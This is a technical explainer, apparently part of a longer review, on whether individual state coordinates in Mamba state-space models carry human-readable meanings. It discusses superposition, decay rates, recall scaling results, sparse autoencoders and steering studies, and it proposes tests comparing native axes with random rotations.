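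All the Mamba-2 results also depend on the axes in which the model stores its state, and its recurrence doesn't favor those axes over others. Suppose the model writes to its state only along (1, 1) in one text and only along (1, −1) in another. If the layer reads both stored coordinates equally strongly, the two have equal energy in both texts, so they are equally important in each. After a 45° rotation of the axes, one coordinate carries everything in the first text and the other carries everything in the second. Mamba-1's decay rates generally rule out such a rotation.

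## Do single state coordinates carry meanings a person can read?

A mode could be equally important in every text and still not match any concept a person could name, because it sums everything the layer writes to it. Whether it matches a concept depends on what the layer learns to write there.

### Why one mode could hold several things

Nothing in Mamba's architecture favours write maps with a single large entry, so one token usually changes all of a channel's modes.

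Several items can also share a few modes. Suppose a layer has two modes that don't decay, and it writes item A as (1, 0), item B as (−0.5, 0.87) and item C as (−0.5, −0.87). If the state holds only item B, a read map of (−0.5, 0.87) returns 1, while the read maps for A and C return −0.5. The layer can tell the items apart, but neither coordinate represents just one item, because the first is −0.5 for both B and C and the second is nonzero for both. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

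Each layer of the smallest public Mamba has 1,536 channels with 16 modes each, for a total of 24,576 state coordinates. But the channels share one write map, so the same 16 numbers determine how every channel divides its input among its modes, while a text contains far more than 16 things worth distinguishing.

### Why different lifetimes could separate information

The argument for readable modes is based on how quickly each mode decays. An open quotation mark matters until the quotation ends, while the first half of a split word matters for only a token or two. If they shared a mode, fast decay would erase the quotation mark too early, and slow decay would let old word fragments build up and obscure it. Training may therefore put the two kinds of information in different modes.

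Distinct decay rates also damage codes that spread an item over several modes. Suppose two modes have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and the layer writes one item as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so a suitable read map can retrieve either item without interference from the other. As the items age, both directions turn towards the slow mode:

| Tokens since writing | First item | Second item | Cosine between them |
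| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, −0.5 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.73, 0.13 | 0.73, −0.13 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.59, 0.03 | 0.59, −0.03 | 0.99 |

After five tokens, the items are almost indistinguishable. If each item were written to its own mode, they would stay perpendicular, although the one in the fast mode would soon fade. Superposition therefore works best among modes with similar decay rates. In Mamba-2, all of a head's modes share one decay rate, so decay doesn't change the directions of stored items, and this reason to align them with the native axes doesn't apply.

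However, sorting information by lifetime doesn't necessarily sort it by meaning, because many kinds of information need to last equally long and could share a group of slow modes in superposition. Mamba-1 can also separate lifetimes by channel instead of by mode, as the long-memory channels in Falcon Mamba suggest.

### A recall model whose raw state looks random

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) explains how a small trained model stores pairs of keys and values. The prompt lists the pairs, such as A 6 B 3 C 7, and later repeats some of the keys. The model has to answer each repeated key with its value.

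They trained a one-layer Mamba without gates, nonlinearities, normalization or step sizes, and set every decay multiplier to 1, so nothing fades. They kept the short convolution, which lets the layer combine each token with the previous one. The state update is then

H_t = H_{t−1} + x_t B_tᵀ

When the model reads a fact, B_t represents the key and x_t carries the value.

If a model had as many modes as the vocabulary has tokens, each key could have its own mode, and the state would contain a readable table with a 1 wherever a key and a value belong together. Koren and colleagues prove that this arrangement gives perfect recall, but it needs an unrealistically large state. A compressed version gives each key a direction in the state space, with different keys nearly perpendicular. The number of modes it needs grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues compare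 this version to a hash table, a data structure that converts each key into a short code and uses it to find the value.

For a prompt with F facts and one query, the predicted probability of a correct answer is about

Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, N is the number of modes, D is the width of the token vectors and V is the vocabulary size. For 16 facts, 16 modes, a width of 64 and a vocabulary of 1,024, this gives 97%. Half of the vocabulary consists of keys, so 512 possible keys have to share 16 modes. The accuracy of trained models closely followed the formula.

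The raw state of these models looked random. But when Koren and colleagues multiplied it on one side by the weights that turn tokens into read maps, and on the other by the weights that turn the layer's output into token scores, they got a table of keys and values that closely matched the facts in the prompt.

Any model that recalls the facts correctly will produce a table in which the right values stand out, because each column shows how the model would answer one possible query. The weights provide better evidence about the mechanism than the table does. Koren and colleagues combined the weights into products that don't depend on the choice of axes, and found from these that the model compares the query only with stored keys and outputs only stored values.

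The study didn't test single coordinates. Koren and colleagues point out that rotating the weights gives equivalent solutions, so they looked for evidence that stays the same under rotation. Testing single modes would also mean little in their simplified model, because it has no distinct decay rates and no activation on B and C to distinguish one set of state axes from another. The apparent randomness of its state is therefore weak evidence about Mamba-1, whose decay rates differ.

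They also trained a full Mamba, with its nonlinearities and decay, on the same task. Its accuracy followed the same formula after they adjusted one constant. This suggests that the full model also compresses keys, but it doesn't show which axes the model uses.

### Reconstructing text from the whole state

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) studied what kinds of information Mamba forgets. They ran public models with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters on texts of 4 to 256 tokens and passed the final state to a second Mamba they had trained to reconstruct the original text.

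For the smallest model, the overlap score between the original text and its reconstruction fell from 98.6 out of 100 at 4 tokens to 66.6 at 256. The recurrence may contribute little to the high score for very short texts, because the second model also received the values that the short convolution keeps from the last few tokens.

Mamba lost more information from numbers, mathematical text, names of organizations and tweets in African American Vernacular English than from other kinds of text. In news text, the reconstructions omitted 50.8% of the numbers with the smallest model and 22.7% with the largest. Hossain and colleagues found that the categories Mamba tends to lose contain tokens that are rarer in its training data.

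This analysis covers the whole state, not individual modes, channels or directions. The second model can learn to combine coordinates, so it could recover a number whether it is held in one coordinate or spread over thousands. We therefore can't infer from Mamba's poor memory for numbers that it has a "number mode" that fades too quickly.

### Steering through "activation subspaces"

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) amplified parts of Mamba's internal activity and reported better benchmark scores. They define an activation subspace as a weighted sum of a layer's hidden states over the tokens of a text. That definition would give one vector per text, but they count 768 subspaces in the smallest Mamba.

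That number is the width of the model's token vectors, so each "subspace" appears to be a single coordinate of a vector of that width. If so, the units are closer to channels than to modes, since the vector has only 768 coordinates and a layer has 24,576 modes.

In layer 20, Sunku Mohan and colleagues selected 668 of these coordinates because their values varied strongly between texts. They set each one to zero in turn and measured how well the model predicted the next token. This lowered accuracy by at least 2% for 435 coordinates and made little difference for 155. They then multiplied the 435 by 5 and the 155 by 2. This kind of steering reportedly improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks.

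These results are hard to interpret. The initial selection includes 87% of all the coordinates, far more than a small set of specialized units. The paper also reports a 17.5% improvement on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its table of control experiments lists Mamba's IFEval accuracy as 72.5% both with and without steering. In the same table, steering randomly chosen subspaces lowered accuracy to 67.0%. This supports the paper's method of selecting coordinates, but the experiment doesn't compare the native axes with rotated ones.

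They also describe some units as detectors of particular tokens, such as "the" or "apple". These labels need a comparison with rotated axes too, because with tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, almost any direction will respond unusually strongly to some token. They themselves found that the units are polysemantic, meaning one unit responds to several unrelated things.

### Sparse autoencoders on the recurrent state

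A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each vector from only a few of them. Researchers use it when individual coordinates are hard to interpret. *Towards Universality* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare a small Mamba with a small transformer. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) trained one with 12,288 directions on the 768-number vectors in Mamba's residual stream. Because the residual stream carries information between layers, those directions don't describe what individual modes hold.

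*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the recurrent state itself. Most of the experiments use a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters and Gated DeltaNet layers; the rest use Mamba-2 and RWKV-7. In the Qwen model, each head's state is a 128 × 128 matrix, and each token writes the product of a key and a value to it. The learned units have the same form, so each is a direction that can involve all 16,384 entries of the matrix.

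Young tested the units by replacing the model's write at a token with the most active unit there, then comparing the effect on the model's predictions with that of deleting the write. The replacement disturbed the predictions less than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in the Qwen model and 88.1% of 2,500 in Mamba-2. Replacing the write with a random unit typically disturbed them more than deletion did.

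Some units have plausible descriptions. One is active at punctuation next to list numbers, and another at fragments of newly introduced proper names. In a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, amplifying units that are more active at sentence boundaries reduced line breaks from 16.8 to 11.2 per 400 tokens. A similar intervention on units for proper names did not change how many capitalized words the model wrote.

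But the units depend heavily on the autoencoder's training run. When Young retrained it with a different random seed, fewer than 1% of the units had a close match in the new dictionary. The units' directions may be easier to describe than native coordinates, but the model determines them much less well.

The replacement test is also easy to pass, since a unit only has to do better than no write at all. Even the Mamba-2 units that best matched the model's writes were almost perpendicular to them, with a median cosine of 0.06, and units with a higher cosine weren't better replacements, so it's unclear what part of a write's content the replacements preserve. In the larger Qwen model, replacement did better than deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance.

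Young attributes the poor match in Mamba-2 to its write rule, which the paper calls diagonal. This explanation is doubtful because Mamba-2's write, x_t B_tᵀ, is also a product of two vectors.

Young's controls are random and perpendicular directions, so none of this tests the native axes. The replacement results also come mostly from recurrences without a separate decay for each coordinate. RWKV-7 has separate decays, but replacement beat deletion in only 45.3% of cases there.

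### Deleting single modes and looking for outliers

*SparseSSM* (2025) comes closer to individual modes. Its method for pruning Mamba's decay matrix A records the hidden state as the model processes text. Each entry of A belongs to one mode of one channel. Setting an entry to zero would make the mode's multiplier exp(Δ_t A) equal to 1, so the mode's state would stop decaying, but the mode would not be deleted.

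Bhattacharya's deletions showed that the important modes change with the text. Each deletion removes a mode's contribution exactly, but the experiment measures the size of the resulting error, not which ability suffers. Better evidence that a mode has a meaning would be a specific failure, for example if deleting it made a model fail to close quotation marks but barely changed its other predictions.

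Outliers could provide indirect evidence that single coordinates carry meaning. If large values in the state keep appearing on the same few coordinates, those axes are probably special, since a random rotation would spread the values out.

In Mamba-1, however, a large mode needn't be special in this sense, because its scale is partly arbitrary and slow modes accumulate more input.

Kurtosis is a better measure because it doesn't depend on scale. It is the average fourth power of a coordinate's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A coordinate that is 0 at 99% of tokens, 10 at 0.5% and −10 at 0.5% has a kurtosis of 100. Mixing 16 independent coordinates of this kind in equal parts lowers the kurtosis to about 9. If rotating a trained model's state causes a similar drop, the model's native coordinates are sparser than mixtures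 of them.

### Comparing native axes with random rotations

Researchers could test alignment directly by recording hidden states over many texts and comparing the sparsity and outliers of the native coordinates with those of randomly rotated ones. Before rotating, they would rescale every native coordinate to the same variance, because the original scale is arbitrary.

People would also have to judge whether the coordinates mean anything. They could read the passages where a coordinate has its most extreme values and write a description of it, without knowing whether it is native or rotated. Other people would then use the description to predict the coordinate's values in new passages. This would guard against descriptions that sound convincing but fit only the original passages.

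The test should include models with distinct decay rates and models with shared ones:

| Where native axes do better | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Only with distinct decay rates | Separate decay rates help align the state with concepts |
| With both distinct and shared rates | Another cause, such as an activation or the Adam optimizer |
| With neither | The state isn't noticeably aligned with the native axes |

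Training pairs of models that differ only in whether their modes share a decay rate would be a better way to test the effect of sharing. Comparing the public Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models can't separate that effect, because they also differ in state size, normalization and the activation on B and C.

Native axes could still look more meaningful than rotated ones just because they separate timescales. A very fast mode holds little more than the latest input, so its most extreme values may all come at similar tokens, which makes it easy to describe. Rotation mixes it with slower modes and blurs this pattern.

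Rotating only modes with similar time constants would reduce this problem, but it would also remove most of the decay differences the test is meant to examine. An untrained model with the same decay rates would be a better baseline. If the native axes have a larger advantage in the trained model than in the untrained one, the difference must come from what the model learned to write to its state.

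A causal test would compare deleting one native coordinate with deleting one rotated direction of the same energy. If native coordinates carry separate meanings, deleting one should damage a narrower set of abilities than deleting a rotated direction.

No published study appears to have run this comparison. Shang and colleagues came closest by testing random native coordinates and random rotated directions in Mamba-2, but they measured only perplexity, and their models used shared decay.

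Young's released code and trained autoencoders would allow a partial test of whether the learned directions lie close to the native axes. In a random direction in 128 dimensions, the largest entry typically accounts for about 6% of the squared length. A much larger share in many learned directions would suggest alignment. The same check on Mamba-1, where distinct decay rates fix the axes, would require a sparse autoencoder trained on its hidden state.
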